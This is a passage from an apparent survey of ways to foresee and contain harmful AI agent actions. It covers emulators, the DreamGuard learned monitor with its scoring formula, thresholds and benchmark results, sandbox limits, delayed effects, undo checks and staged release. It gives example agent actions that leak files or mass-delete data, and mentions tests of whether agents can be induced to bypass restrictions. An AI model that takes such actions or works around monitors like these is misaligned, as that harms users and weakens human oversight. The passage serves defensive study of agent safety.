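In *MockMaster*, Asif, Puerto and colleagues (2026) generate stand-ins from API specifications for less than $0.20 per service. They report that the method exercised an acceptable share of the code in nine of ten test services and exposed 119 distinct server errors. These are good results for finding bugs, but they don't measure how closely a stand-in resembles the service it replaces.

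Developers deliberately leave some behavior out of even a careful emulator. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes an emulated Amazon deployment that runs the same programs as the real one, with the same memory limits, but doesn't reproduce the network between the programs or the real services' delays and request limits. If an agent deleted thousands of files, the real service might start refusing requests partway through and leave some files in place, while the emulator would delete them all.

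### Learned predictors

A learned predictor estimates an action's consequences from past runs without executing anything. General-purpose models did this poorly for the hidden workflows in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but a model trained for the job might do better. Lin, Yu and colleagues designed one such model, *DreamGuard* (August 2026), to catch sequences in which each step looks harmless. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link.

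DreamGuard first uses a small language model to turn the user's instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A second network keeps a running summary of the session and uses it, along with the proposed action, to predict the summary after the action. The predicted summary is another list of numbers, which the researchers trained to preserve information about danger, rather than a list of changed files or records.

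Two scores come from the predicted state. The hazard score, h, estimates whether this action would cause harm directly. The early-warning score estimates whether the session is heading toward harm. During training, its target was 1 for a harmful step and for the step just before it, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. DreamGuard averages the early-warning scores in two ways, giving a long-term average l and a recent average r, and combines all the evidence:

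S = 1 − (1 − w₁h)(1 − w₂l)(1 − w₃r)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each score counts. S rises if any score is high. DreamGuard blocks the action if h exceeds one threshold, interrupts the agent if S exceeds another, and otherwise lets the action run.

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds only on SafetyDrift, a collection of sessions in which risk builds over several steps. They then tested it on separate SafetyDrift sessions and on three other benchmarks, which consist mostly of attacks on agents.

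| Benchmark | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

Performance fell on all three unfamiliar benchmarks. On AgentDojo, another monitor, AgentDoG-1.5, caught almost the same share of harmful sessions while interrupting only 19.6% of the harmless ones. The SafetyDrift test also seems small, since every detection and false alarm rate reported for it is a multiple of 1/27. The 3.7% false alarm rate may therefore be a single false alarm. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from each new system, which seems necessary if the false alarm rate can rise from 4% to 29%.

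Predicting the next state helped DreamGuard avoid interrupting harmless sessions. When it scored the current state instead, it caught about as many harmful sessions on ASSE-Security but interrupted 25.4% of the harmless ones, up from 9.8%. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per action, while SafePred, which has a language model reason about the consequences, took more than ten seconds on average.

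In a live test, DreamGuard supervised an agent through 100 cases with imitation tools. The agent avoided harm in 35 of the 48 unsafe cases with DreamGuard, 32 with Mou and colleagues' TS-Guard, and nine without a monitor. It completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks with either monitor and 49 without one. DreamGuard's advantage over TS-Guard is only three cases, and a test with imitation tools couldn't show how it would handle a real company's hidden rules.

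DreamGuard could learn about the mirroring rule only if its training data included past deletions and their effects on the backup site. If the log recorded only "folder deleted", the training data would also omit the loss of the backup. A new rule would cause the same problem until enough examples had accumulated. A predictor of this kind uses little enough compute to run before every action, but its verdict doesn't include the predicted effects, so a person can't use it to work out what to check.

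### Messages, payments and delayed effects

A sandbox cannot reproduce some of an action's effects. It can show that a program would send an email, but not whether the recipient would forward it or act on it. A test payment shows that the request has the right format, but the real bank may still decline it or charge a fee.

A test on a complete copy of the system can still miss delayed effects. Suppose a cleanup program runs every night and permanently deletes the files of any project without a main folder. If an agent deletes a main folder and the trial ends one minute later, the tester will miss the loss of the project's other files. The tester could move the copy's clock forward and let the program run. This works if the delay depends on the clock and the program is part of the copy, but it won't reproduce the actions of a person, such as an employee who reviews inactive projects at the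 end of each quarter.

Delaying the final step can make some of these effects reversible for a while. An email tool can queue messages for ten minutes, and many payment systems let a business reserve money on a card before collecting it. The monitor or a person can then inspect the actual message or amount. The delay allows more time to notice a mistake, though it doesn't make the consequences easier to predict.

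### Undo and staged release

Undoing an action reduces the harm from a wrong prediction if someone notices the mistake in time and the undo restores everything that matters. Restoring `/projects/2023` from the trash brings back the files, but perhaps not the partners' links or the backup copy at the other site.

A sandbox can test this. After running action a on the copy, the tester runs the undo step u:

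(c, a) → c′

(c′, u) → c″

Any difference between c and c″ is something the undo step didn't restore. If the trial deletes a folder and then restores it, comparing the shared links before and after shows whether they still work. The same check could test the undo steps named in *POLAR*'s rules. It only covers what the copy includes, so if the copy leaves out the backup site, the check would miss the loss of a backup.

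Staged release limits the damage an action can do by applying it to a few items first. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing whole agents in similar stages, first in simulated environments and then in an isolated sandbox, before giving them access to real tools. It suggests keeping two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its restrictions.

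For a single large action, the stages can be batches. An agent that has to delete 500 folders could delete ten, wait for someone to check the backup site and the affected links, and then continue. If a hidden side effect occurs for a share q of the folders, the chance that a random first batch of k folders reveals it is about:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 10%, a batch of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one affected folder, and a batch of 30 has a 96% chance. To detect the effect, someone still has to look in the right place and wait long enough for delayed rules to run. The first batch also does harm if the effect is irreversible, although losing one backup is much better than losing 50.

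Small batches can miss effects that begin at a threshold. The clearance workflow in the ServiceNow example starts only at a user's fourth asset, so a pilot that gave one laptop each to ten new employees wouldn't trigger it. An action with a single target, such as deleting the only production database, can't be split into batches.
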